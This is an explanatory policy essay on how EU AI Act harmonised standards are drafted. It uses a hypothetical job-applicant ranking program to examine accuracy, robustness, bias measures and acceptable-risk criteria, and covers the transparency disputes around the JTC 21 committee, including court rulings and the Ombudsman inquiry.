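The European Commission's 2025 request for AI standards is also more flexible than the checklist. It allows "process-based" and "methodology-based" specifications alongside technical ones, and calls for objectively verifiable criteria only "where applicable". A process-based clause mainly regulates what a firm does, so a drafter could follow the request and still break the rule that requirements should concern the product.

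### What the February 2025 review found

In February 2025, officials reviewed the AI drafts against this checklist. They found fault with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The European Commission said the review had shown the committee which gaps remained and what the Commission expected. It gave no examples and did not say whether the drafts had too much detail or too little.

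The standards are more likely to specify too little than too much. In 2024 the JRC warned against standards with a large number of requirements, "especially if these are overly abstract or open". It wanted drafters to state the criteria that providers must follow when choosing a method and assessors must follow when checking that choice.

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, still shows the second problem, how the standards fit together. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 version of the draft, has one normative reference, to a planned standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. A provider cannot fully apply the risk standard without the planned one. By July, JTC 21 had split the planned standard into three parts, so the reference already needed correcting.

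### Accuracy and robustness

Suppose a clause required the program that ranks job applicants to classify 90% of them correctly as suitable or unsuitable. A tester runs it on 400 past applications. Even if the true rate is exactly 90%, chance alone will shift the measured rate by up to about three percentage points in 19 out of 20 tests. The margin is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.029

With about 3,500 applications, it shrinks to one point. A standard can prescribe the sample size and a rule for results close to the limit, so drafters can solve the problem of reproducibility.

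The 90% accuracy threshold is harder to defend. If nine in ten applicants are unsuitable, a program that rejects everyone meets it but is useless. Testers also have no neutral record of who was suitable, so they have to rely on past recruiters' verdicts or on how people performed once hired. Two testers could apply the same clause using different records and get different results, which could not happen when measuring the contrast between two colours on a screen.

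In its request, the European Commission therefore asked for standards that require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" accuracy metrics and levels, not for a single threshold. Article 15 of the Act also requires providers to state those levels in the instructions for use. An inspector can then repeat the provider's test and check whether the declared figure is true, but has no clause for judging whether it is high enough.

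Robustness means a system keeps working when something goes wrong around it, such as an error in the input. A clause could require the ranking to stay the same when an applicant sends a CV in another file format or misspells a job title. Both are tests of the system itself, and anyone can repeat them. But they cover only the disturbances somebody anticipated. The JRC accepted that a standard may be unable to list every technique for robustness or prescribe how to measure it in every system.

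ISO and IEC's draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 describes how to use statistics to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its final ballot ran until 27 April 2026, according to ETUC. The standard could help a provider estimate how often small changes to a CV alter the ranking, but somebody would still have to decide whether one altered ranking in a hundred is acceptable.

### Human oversight, data and logs

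Under Article 14, a recruiter must be able to change a program's ranking of applicants. An inspector can check this in a minute, but finding out whether recruiters do change the ranking when the program is wrong takes an experiment.

Suppose 20 recruiters each review a set of rankings with five planted errors, and together they catch 60 of the 100. This result doesn't show whether the software is at fault. The recruiters, who don't work for the provider, may have been tired or badly trained, and recruiters at another company might catch 80. Such a test measures the software and its users together, so it fits poorly with a checklist of product properties.

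The JRC nevertheless wanted standards to define how providers test oversight measures, with human participants where necessary. The Commission's request gives drafters little help with this. Its general part refers to specific requirements for human oversight in particular sectors or uses, but its section on oversight only instructs them to cover all of Article 14. ISO and IEC have been preparing guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, but guidance alone cannot support a presumption of conformity.

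Requirements on data look easier to test, because a tester can count what is in a dataset. According to ETUC, the draft standard on datasets, prEN 18284, defines metrics and a method for assessing whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. But the same dataset can pass for one customer and fail for another. If 12% of the CVs used in training came from people over 50, that share matches the applicants at an employer where 12% are over 50, but is far too low for one where 30% are, and the provider may sell to both. The standard can prescribe the comparison, but the right share depends on where the program will be used.

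Even a correct dataset can teach a program to discriminate. If recruiters used to reject good applicants because of their age, a dataset that accurately records their decisions can teach the program to do the same.

Logging is the easiest of the requirements to test. The JRC thought a standard could set the minimum that every log must contain, including the time, the version of the system and what the user did. An inspector could run ten rankings and look for ten complete entries. The provider still has to decide which other events matter for its own system.

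### Acceptable risk to fundamental rights

Under Article 9, the risk that remains after the provider's precautions must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Providers must also test their systems against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose, but the Act gives no figures for these.

JTC 21 has not supplied them either. The draft risk standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to its scope. Several clauses explain how a provider should arrive at its criteria, both for individual risks and for the overall risk that remains. One annex discusses how the protection of fundamental rights varies and how to set criteria for interference with them, and another covers objective evidence. Both annexes are informative, so a provider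 can depart from them and still follow the standard.

Leaving the level open is defensible. A manufacturer of power tools can compare a cut finger with a lost one, but there is no agreed scale for comparing a lost finger with a job application rejected because of age, and a committee that invented one would be making a political decision.

### Three error rates that cannot all be equal

The difficulty of choosing remains even when every quantity is easy to measure. Suppose the ranking program has an extra function that rejects applicants if it predicts that they would leave within a year. The provider tests it on 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people whom employers have hired in the past, so it knows who left. Of the younger people 50% did, and of the older people 20%. (All the figures are invented.)

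| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Left within a year | 500 | 200 |
| Stayed | 500 | 800 |
| Leavers the program would have rejected | 400 | 160 |
| Leavers it missed | 100 | 40 |
| Stayers it would have rejected | 100 | 40 |
| Precision (share of rejections that were right) | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate (share of leavers missed) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate (share of stayers rejected) | 20% | 5% |

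The provider can truthfully report that the program treats both groups alike, because 80% of its rejections are correct in each group and it misses the same share of leavers in each. But a younger applicant who would have stayed can also truthfully object that applicants like her are four times as likely to be wrongly rejected as their counterparts in the other group.

Careless engineering is not to blame. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017, in work on tools that predict reoffending, that the rates depend on one another:

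FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, PPV the precision, FNR the miss rate, and p the base rate, here the share of people who leave. The formula follows from counting rejections in a group of N people. The program correctly rejects (1 − FNR) × p × N leavers and wrongly rejects FPR × (1 − p) × N stayers. The ratio of wrong to correct rejections must equal (1 − PPV) / PPV, and solving for FPR gives the formula.

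The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for the younger group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for the older group. If precision and miss rates are equal and the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, except in extreme cases such as a program that never rejects a stayer.

The provider could equalise the false positive rates, but only by making another measure unequal. To lower the younger group's rate to 5% at the same precision, the program could wrongly reject only 25 people and rightly reject only 100, so it would miss 80% of the younger leavers. If it instead wrongly rejected 160 older stayers rather than 40, the false positive rates and miss rates would match, but precision for older applicants would fall to 50% and nobody would be better off.

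Even a measure with an established name can be applied in more than one way. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), a technical report on bias adopted from ISO and IEC, covers several such measures, including equality of opportunity, predictive equality, equalised odds and demographic parity. Computer scientists usually define equality of opportunity as an equal rate of correct positive results across groups. If "positive" means that the program predicts a departure, the example satisfies the measure, because the rate is 80% in both groups. If it means that the applicant gets through, the example fails, because 95% of the older stayers get through but only 80% of the younger ones.

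### Choose, prescribe a procedure or stay silent

A standard could choose one measure and set a limit. US federal guidelines from 1978 offer a model. They treat a selection rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of another's as a warning sign. In the example, 50% of younger and 80% of older applicants get through, a ratio of 0.625, so the program would fail a four-fifths limit.

However, the American rule only starts an inquiry, whereas a limit in a cited European standard would create a presumption that the provider has complied. EU law allows some practices that put a group at a disadvantage if they pursue a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A court therefore has to consider the employer's reasons, which a ratio doesn't measure. A committee that set a general limit would come close to interpreting discrimination law, which the Commission tells it to avoid in its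 checklist. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for the national equality bodies that help victims of discrimination, has a section on whether standards will decide when AI is too biased.

There is also little agreement on which measure to choose. In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) describe bias and fairness as highly contested, "even (or perhaps especially)" in technical fields, and see this as a serious challenge for the drafters at CEN and CENELEC.

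A standard could prescribe a procedure for choosing a measure instead of choosing one itself. The provider would have to identify who suffers from each kind of error, select a measure, justify it, set a limit before testing and record the result. An inspector could check each step. But two providers with identical programs could choose different measures, so that one passed and the other failed. Whether that leaves "room for arbitrary choices" depends on how strictly the standard regulates the reasons a provider may give.

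Standards writers can also leave open the question of what is fair. Danish Standards, the national body that runs JTC 21's secretariat, has published a specification on bias that gives no guidance on fairness and leaves readers to decide which biases they want, taking account of the law and their own values. This is sensible for a document meant to raise awareness among officials, buyers and citizens. But a harmonised standard that did the same could hardly support a presumption that a provider had dealt with bias properly.

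### What the drafts do

JTC 21's drafts mostly prescribe procedures. The risk draft is the clearest example, since it tells providers how to set limits but lets them choose the limits. National bodies have only recently finished collecting comments on it. In Germany, the public enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry by DIN, the German standards body.

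The draft on bias, prEN 18283, defines "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias. DIN lists a draft edition for November 2026. The scope does not name a preferred measure of fairness. It includes bias that is unwanted by the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) "according to their specification of the AI system". In February, ETUC summarised the draft more narrowly, as addressing bias that the provider and deployer did not intend.

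Under this wording, if the specification of the ranking program says that it should find people who will stay, the provider could say that the gap between 20% and 5% is not "unwanted", because it is a side effect of doing that well. But Article 10 of the Act requires providers to look for biases that are likely to affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, whatever the provider wanted. The scope uses the word "includes", so the clauses may go further than the specification. If they do not, the Commission should restrict the citation on this point.

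Accuracy and robustness used to share a draft, prEN 18229-2. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as offering "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular users, fields or applications, so it too sets out a procedure. JTC 21 has since split the draft into Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says that Part 4 is not specific to any sector, which makes a numerical threshold unlikely. According to DIN, work on Part 5 began on 4 August 2026, less than 16 months before the duties for Annex III systems start to apply.

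### The medical-device precedent

Supporters of these drafts can answer that standards without fixed limits have given a presumption of conformity for decades in medical devices, where mistakes can kill people. EN ISO 13485 covers quality management at medical device manufacturers, and EN ISO 14971 covers their risk management. The Commission cited both in 2022 under the current Medical Devices Regulation, and earlier editions supported the directives it replaced.

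Under ISO 14971, the maker of an infusion pump sets its own criteria for acceptable risk; the standard specifies no maximum number of dosing errors per million hours. The maker also identifies hazards, estimates and reduces the risks, evaluates the remaining risk, and monitors the pump after it is sold. An assessor checks the records of each step. Two makers can set different criteria, and regulators have accepted this.

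JTC 21 evidently had this model in mind. The AI draft's sentence about not specifying acceptable risk levels also appears in ISO 14971, with "manufacturers" instead of "providers". The draft takes its definition of a risk management file from the medical standard and follows nearly the same order of clauses, from management responsibilities and staff competence through risk analysis, evaluation and control to the review of overall remaining risk. The main additions are a chapter on testing and longer rules on setting acceptability criteria. CEN-CENELEC says in the introduction that the draft builds on established principles of risk management for product safety. The JRC had recommended using standards for other product safety laws as a reference, but warned that fundamental rights would be new to them.

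By citing EN 18286, the Commission showed that it accepts this approach for AI as well, at least for Article 17, which is itself about the organisation. Agreement was hard to reach even without technical thresholds. ETUC reported that the draft received 1,288 comments in its public enquiry and failed to get the required approval from the national bodies. JTC 21 had to revise it before the formal vote in June.

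The medical standards are a better precedent than EN 301 549 for quality and risk management because they deal with the same kind of duty and show that a presumption of conformity doesn't require a numerical threshold. EN 301 549 remains the better model for logging and for parts of the instructions for use, where a committee can write a list and an inspector can check each item.

The medical precedent also shows that a standard can fall short of the law it is meant to support. The European edition of ISO 14971 published in 2012 listed seven points on which the standard differed from the directives. For example, the standard let manufacturers decide which risks were acceptable. It also let them stop reducing a risk once it was as low as "reasonably practicable", which allowed them to consider cost, although the directives required them to reduce risks as far as possible. Manufacturers who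 had followed the standard in good faith learned that it was not enough on these points.

The AI Act could produce the same conflict. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". A provider whose own criteria allow it to stop earlier may meet the standard but not the law. The Commission should check for this conflict when it reviews the risk standard's correspondence table.

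### What a good process leaves unproven

Suppose the provider of the ranking program follows the risk standard. The provider records that wrongful rejection harms applicants, consults experts, and decides that the false positive rates of two age groups may differ by up to 20 percentage points. The test shows a difference of 15 points, so the provider files the result and sells the program.

An inspector would find every document in order, but the presumption of conformity covers only the way the provider managed the risk. It does not establish that 20 points was a reasonable limit, because no clause sets one, or that the program is fair to the 100 younger people in the test whom it would have rejected by mistake. When a standard sets a contrast ratio, the committee has decided what is good enough, and an authority that disagrees has to challenge the standard. A process standard leaves that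 decision to the provider, so the authority needs to be free to challenge the provider.

Under the Act, authorities can rebut the presumption of conformity. Under Article 82, they can also demand corrective measures from a provider whose system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But they would have to build the case themselves, using their own tests and judgement of what is acceptable.

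ISO 14971 has always been one of several checks on the safety of medical devices. Manufacturers must also carry out a clinical evaluation, which examines evidence of how well a device works in patients. Other standards set measurable limits for particular products, such as how much electric current may leak into a patient's body. For most devices above the lowest risk class, an independent notified body reviews the manufacturer's work.

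The AI Act lets providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, and it requires nothing like a clinical evaluation before an employer uses a ranking program. Providers of those systems would therefore get the benefits of the medical model without most of its safeguards. The comparison is strongest for AI inside medical devices, where the existing checks still apply, and weakest for recruitment, education and credit.

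Drafters can reduce the gap without setting one limit for every system. They could require the provider to choose and justify each measure and limit before testing, report results separately for the groups most likely to be harmed, and keep the test data so that an inspector can repeat the test. An authority could then accept the results and dispute only the limit. After a few years of reviewing these records, it would also know what limits competent providers choose, and a later edition of the standard could make common practice the minimum.

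JTC 21 could already set accuracy levels for some systems. The European Commission's request allows metrics and defined levels of accuracy for particular kinds of system "where justified", as well as specifications for the biometric uses in Annex III. Face recognition is a good candidate because the US standards institute NIST has for years published the error rates of many algorithms, including differences between demographic groups. A standard also has the greatest legal effect here, since a provider that applies the cited standards in full may avoid an outside assessor. If JTC 21 writes only procedures for these systems too, a company could choose its own error limits, check its own software against them and sell it without anyone else testing it.

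## Who writes the standards, who may read them and who answers for them?

Anyone could follow the drafting of WCAG 2.0 online and see who took part. JTC 21, the committee drafting the AI standards, doesn't publish its minutes or the names of its experts' employers, and the national standards bodies sell the finished standards. The EU's Court of Justice has held that cited standards are part of EU law and that the public must be able to read them, but it has not decided whether the public may also see how they are made. Secrecy matters more for AI than it did for websites, because the committee has to decide how much freedom providers get to judge what risk and bias are acceptable.

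### Drafting in public and drafting in committee

Large technology companies also helped to write the W3C's accessibility guidelines, WCAG 2.0, but anyone can look up who represented them. An appendix names the people who worked on the guidelines and, in most cases, their employers, which included Adobe, Google, IBM, Microsoft and SAP, as well as universities and US government agencies. The W3C working group held its discussions on a public mailing list, published its minutes and recorded how it dealt with comments on its drafts.

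Readers can also see what the group argued about. In 2006 the accessibility specialist Lisa Seeman formally objected to the draft's claim to address learning and cognitive disabilities. Her objection is still online and is a starting point for readers who want to know why the final text warns of its limits for people with these disabilities.

The European organisations turned WCAG into EN 301 549 in their own committees, which were less open than W3C's, though the European Disability Forum took part throughout. ETSI publishes its standards for free, so a blind resident, a web designer and a judge can all download the standard a town's website must meet to get the presumption of conformity.

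JTC 21 follows the rules of CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that, under these rules, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in the work. Under a code of conduct presented at the start of each meeting, participants must not reveal who said something that is not in the official minutes. ETUC warns readers of its newsletter on AI standards that all current projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details.

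| | WCAG 2.0 | JTC 21's AI standards |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Published on the web as work went on | Open to the public during the enquiry, through the national bodies |
| Minutes | Public | For participants only |
| Experts | Named, mostly with their employers | No public list of employers |
| Finished text | Free | Sold by the national bodies; available from the Commission on request once cited |

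CEN and CENELEC replied to the Ombudsman that they had done more to inform the public about AI than was usual for other standards. They pointed to JTC 21's website, a LinkedIn group and the ETUC newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. Outsiders can learn from these which standards are coming and when, but not who proposed a clause or what the committee rejected.

Confidentiality may let competitors talk more freely about weaknesses in their products, because nobody can quote them. CEN and CENELEC also hold the exploitation rights in what the experts write, for the benefit of the national bodies that sell the standards, and free drafts could reduce those bodies' sales. Neither is a strong reason to withhold the names of the experts' employers. Publishing a list of who worked on EN 18286 would not stop anyone from buying the standard.

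### Unions, consumers and small firms

A consumer group can argue for a clause in one of JTC 21's working groups, but only the national standards bodies vote on the finished text, so the group has to persuade enough of them.

The EU funds four organisations to represent interests that might otherwise be missing, and all four follow the work on AI. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, which produced EN 18286. ETUC, which represents trade unions, chairs a task group on inclusiveness that it and Small Business Standards started in January 2023. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all the working groups. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly monitors the work, according to the European Commission. The Commission also lists the children's rights group 5Rights, the equality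 bodies' network Equinet and the non-profit Algorithm Audit as active participants.

The EU gives the four organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their work on standards, and AI is a small part of that work. ETUC's share is €366,000. The Commission says these grants cover most of the costs, but accepts that the organisations still struggle with long procedures, a lack of expertise in standardisation and scattered representation at national level.

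The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights has a less direct role. The AI Act makes it a permanent member of the advisory forum, which the Commission must consult when it requests AI standards or prepares common specifications. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are also permanent members. The agency can comment on what the Commission requests, but it cannot approve or reject a standard that deals with discrimination, which seems a strange omission in a law meant to protect fundamental rights.

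### How many of the experts come from industry?

JTC 21 does not publish its members' affiliations, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, had to establish them itself. In *Bias baked in* (2025), the group counted 143 members and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies.

The European Commission answered by citing a survey, started by JTC 21's inclusiveness group in March 2025, in which "civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no response rate or figure for each group, and the results are on an internal platform that requires a login. It also admitted that it had no official statistics of its own.

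The two findings can both be correct. In an invented committee of 100 experts, 38 work for companies, 17 are consultants and 45 come from universities, authorities and civil society. Industry makes up 55% of the committee if the consultants count as industry, but 62% is independent or from outside industry if the consultants describe themselves as independent. Whether they belong with industry depends on who pays them, and Corporate Europe Observatory had demanded that consultants declare their interests and disclose the clients they represent.

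Even an agreed count of participants would measure influence poorly. A large company can pay someone to attend every meeting and draft text in between, while an academic may manage one meeting in three. National bodies also cast the final votes, and their own members include companies. But without participants' affiliations, outsiders cannot start to check the claim that big companies dominate.

### James Elliott: a private text becomes EU law

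A dispute over a cracked building in Dublin clarified the legal status of harmonised standards. James Elliott Construction had bought crushed stone for a youth centre from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make it swell. The contract required the stone to meet the Irish edition of a European standard, EN 13242, and the builder sued. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had the power to interpret such a standard.

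In its judgment of 27 October 2016 (Case C-613/14), the Court held that it did. A private organisation had written EN 13242, but the Commission had requested it and published its reference, and the standard had legal effects, so it formed part of EU law. The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind a national court deciding under ordinary contract law whether the stone was fit for use.

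The second point limits what an AI provider can expect from following the cited AI standards. If an employer bought a program to rank job applicants, found it useless and sued for its money back, then by the same reasoning the provider could not win simply by showing that it had followed the standards.

The ruling gave the Commission more responsibility. The Court had based its conclusion partly on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards organisations, so the Commission could no longer treat citation as a formality. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had written guidance for the officials who check standards and had moved citations from the information series of the Official Journal to the legislation series. Closer checking takes longer, and manufacturers have complained about it.

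### Public.Resource.Org: the right to read

If a standard is part of the law, people should presumably be able to read it for free. In a 2022 ruling on measuring tar and nicotine in cigarettes, the Court held that ISO methods named in an EU directive could not bind the general public because the Official Journal had not published them. The methods could still bind tobacco companies that had access to the text.

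A more direct test began in 2018, when Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts laws and official standards online, and Right to Know, an Irish transparency group, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three were about toys, including chemistry sets, and the fourth was about nickel that rubs off coated objects. The Commission refused, saying disclosure would harm CEN's commercial interests, and in 2021 the EU's General Court agreed.

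On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal (Case C-588/21 P). It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people may need to read a standard to know whether a product complies with the law. It did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards.

The ruling has applied to the AI Act since 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited EN 18286. Anyone living in the EU can now ask the Commission for the text. A job applicants' association could use it to check a provider's complaints procedure, but having a copy doesn't give the association the right to publish it on its website. The association has to make a request and wait, whereas a disability organisation can download EN 301 549 from ETSI in a minute.

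Free access is a problem for ISO and IEC, which rely on selling their standards. In late 2024 they went to the General Court over the Commission's disclosure of European standards based on their work. If they decide that adoption in Europe means giving their texts away, they may become less willing to allow it. Common specifications raise a similar difficulty, because the Commission might want to copy parts of an existing standard into them. *Common Specifications*, a 2025 policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes the copyright issue as unresolved. The drafters of EN 301 549 avoided this dispute because of W3C's licence.

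### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Neither judgment dealt with minutes, drafts or lists of participants. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was letting JTC 21 work in secret on rules with legal effect. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's papers, and to hold JTC 21 to rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare conflicts of interest.

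The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. She wrote in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the drafters would face "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She also asked the Commission to explain an earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produced or how they produced it. That statement seemed hard to reconcile with the *James Elliott* judgment.

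The European Commission replied in February 2026 that the quotation was incomplete, because it had also said that it could refuse to endorse a finished standard. It accepted that it had to monitor the work in detail, and seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. But it rejected the main demands for openness, arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so there "cannot be an overriding public interest" in disclosing drafts and minutes. It said it was obliged to refuse because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

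The first step of this argument follows from the case law, but the second goes further than the Court did. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process. There may be an overriding public interest in such documents for other reasons, such as their effect on fundamental rights.

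The Commission had also told Corporate Europe Observatory that the department concerned did not receive JTC 21's agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Five of its officials can log in to the committee's folders, but the Commission explained that the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. If so, the officials who will judge the standards can't learn the experts' affiliations from the official list either.

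The Commission had a better answer on conflicts of interest. Its expert groups require members to declare that they have none, which an employee of a company that sells high-risk AI could not do. Applying the rule to JTC 21 would therefore exclude many of the people who know how the systems work. But that objection does not apply to the complainant's other demand, to publish the experts' affiliations, because publication would exclude nobody.

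The inquiry ended with a decision on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that Anjinho found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

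The European Ombudsman's announcement two days later was titled *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission had broken no rule of good administration, but its critics had been right that the process was too closed. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act on her suggestions, and they came too late for EN 18286, which the Commission had cited six weeks earlier.

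### What the new regulation would change

In October 2026, the Commission proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the proposal would create repositories where anyone could read standards developed under EU law for free. Readers would then no longer need to request EN 18286. National and European standards bodies would also have stronger duties to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities.

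The proposal also addresses the dispute over committee membership. According to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), a summary by the Greek open-source organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, standards bodies would have to publish a list of all stakeholders involved in developing each standard. This would make a count like Corporate Europe Observatory's much easier. However, if the list named only a consultant's own firm, it would not show who the consultant was working for.

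Another change could allow more open ways of working by letting the Commission send requests to standards developers other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ expects this to benefit fields such as software, where many important standards come from organisations that EU law does not recognise. If W3C qualified, the Commission could ask it directly for a text, which W3C would draft in public. However, JTC 21 will probably finish most of the first AI standards under the old rules.

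### Should a private committee decide questions of rights?

Greater openness would not satisfy critics who think that a standards committee is the wrong place for some decisions. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), which Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote soon after the Commission proposed the law, makes this case. They argue that most providers will follow the standards because the Act's requirements are vague and standards are the cheapest way to meet them, so CEN and CENELEC will in effect write the rules. They object that these are private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights, that consumer groups and other outsiders have less money and influence there than companies, and that Parliament cannot veto the result.

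In 2024, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed that standards should prescribe minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, and leave the hard ethical choices to the people affected and their representatives. For example, a standard on bias could require the provider of the ranking program to publish the program's error rates for each age group without specifying what difference between them is acceptable.

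JTC 21 has made some progress, but its draft on risk management lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable. This means a private company, rather than a private committee, decides how much discrimination is tolerable. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) argues that limited transparency and oversight leave companies with considerable power. The draft standard on bias has been open for public comment since October 2026, so critics can still try to change it.

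Public authorities already make such decisions in individual cases. Napolitano reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm discriminated in delivering job advertisements. France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found that certain advertisements reached very different numbers of men and women. Unlike JTC 21, such bodies have a legal mandate to interpret discrimination law.

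### The replies

Defenders of the system point first to the Commission's assessment. It has been a real check for AI, as the February 2025 review and the refusal of ISO/IEC 42001 showed. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the law's objectives. It can reject a plainly inadequate measure of fairness. The committee or the provider still chooses between two defensible measures, although the choice may matter a great deal to applicants.

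The formal objection is a weaker check, because the Commission decides the outcome and few members of Parliament have staff who can assess a standard on robustness. The procedure is most useful when an organisation such as Equinet has already found the fault and only needs a government to raise it.

The courts offer a stronger safeguard, at least in individual cases. The presumption of conformity covers the AI Act but not discrimination law, so an older applicant whom the program rejected could win her case even if its provider had followed every standard. A national court can also ask the Court of Justice what a cited standard means, as the Irish court did. It is less clear whether judges could strike down a clause because it protects applicants too little. Campaign groups can rarely challenge a Commission decision directly in the EU courts, because they have to show that it affects them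 individually. In practice, somebody usually has to suffer harm, find out that a program caused it and pay for a lawyer before a case reaches court.

The remaining reply is that officials and judges could not write these standards. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the work needs "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies are the main users of the result. This is persuasive for much of the work, such as working out how many test cases a reliable error rate requires and which events a log can capture without slowing the system down. But engineering expertise is not enough to decide which measure of fairness the law should prefer.

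It would make sense for JTC 21 to write the tests and the rules for reporting results, and for Parliament and the Council to set any limits that determine how much harm a group of people must accept. Alternatively, the Commission could set those limits through common specifications after consulting the Agency for Fundamental Rights. Many limits would depend too much on how the system is used to be fixed in advance. Authorities would have to judge those case by case, and the standard should not give the provider a presumption of conformity on them.

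### Accessibility was already a right

The EU had left a question of rights to a private standard before the AI Act. Since 2011 it has been a party to the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which requires states to ensure access to information and communication technology. W3C chose the contrast ratio of 4.5:1, which affects that access because it determines which people with poor sight a public website has to serve. W3C also decided which criteria belong in level AA.

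Several things made this easier to accept. Parliament and the Council had named an edition of the European standard in the directive, so elected politicians shared the responsibility. The UN convention also obliges governments to consult disabled people, through their organisations, on policies that concern them, and such organisations in Europe had followed the subject for years. The companies that helped write WCAG had commercial interests in it, but the directive placed its duties on public bodies.

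In JTC 21, companies help to write standards for their own products. The people those products affect are also harder to represent than disabled people. Blind people notice when a website doesn't work with a screen reader, but rejected job applicants often don't know that a program made the decision, or that it rejects people of their age more often. They also have no organisation of their own to represent them on the committee. Trade unions and equality bodies come closest, but they have to cover the subject along with all their other work.
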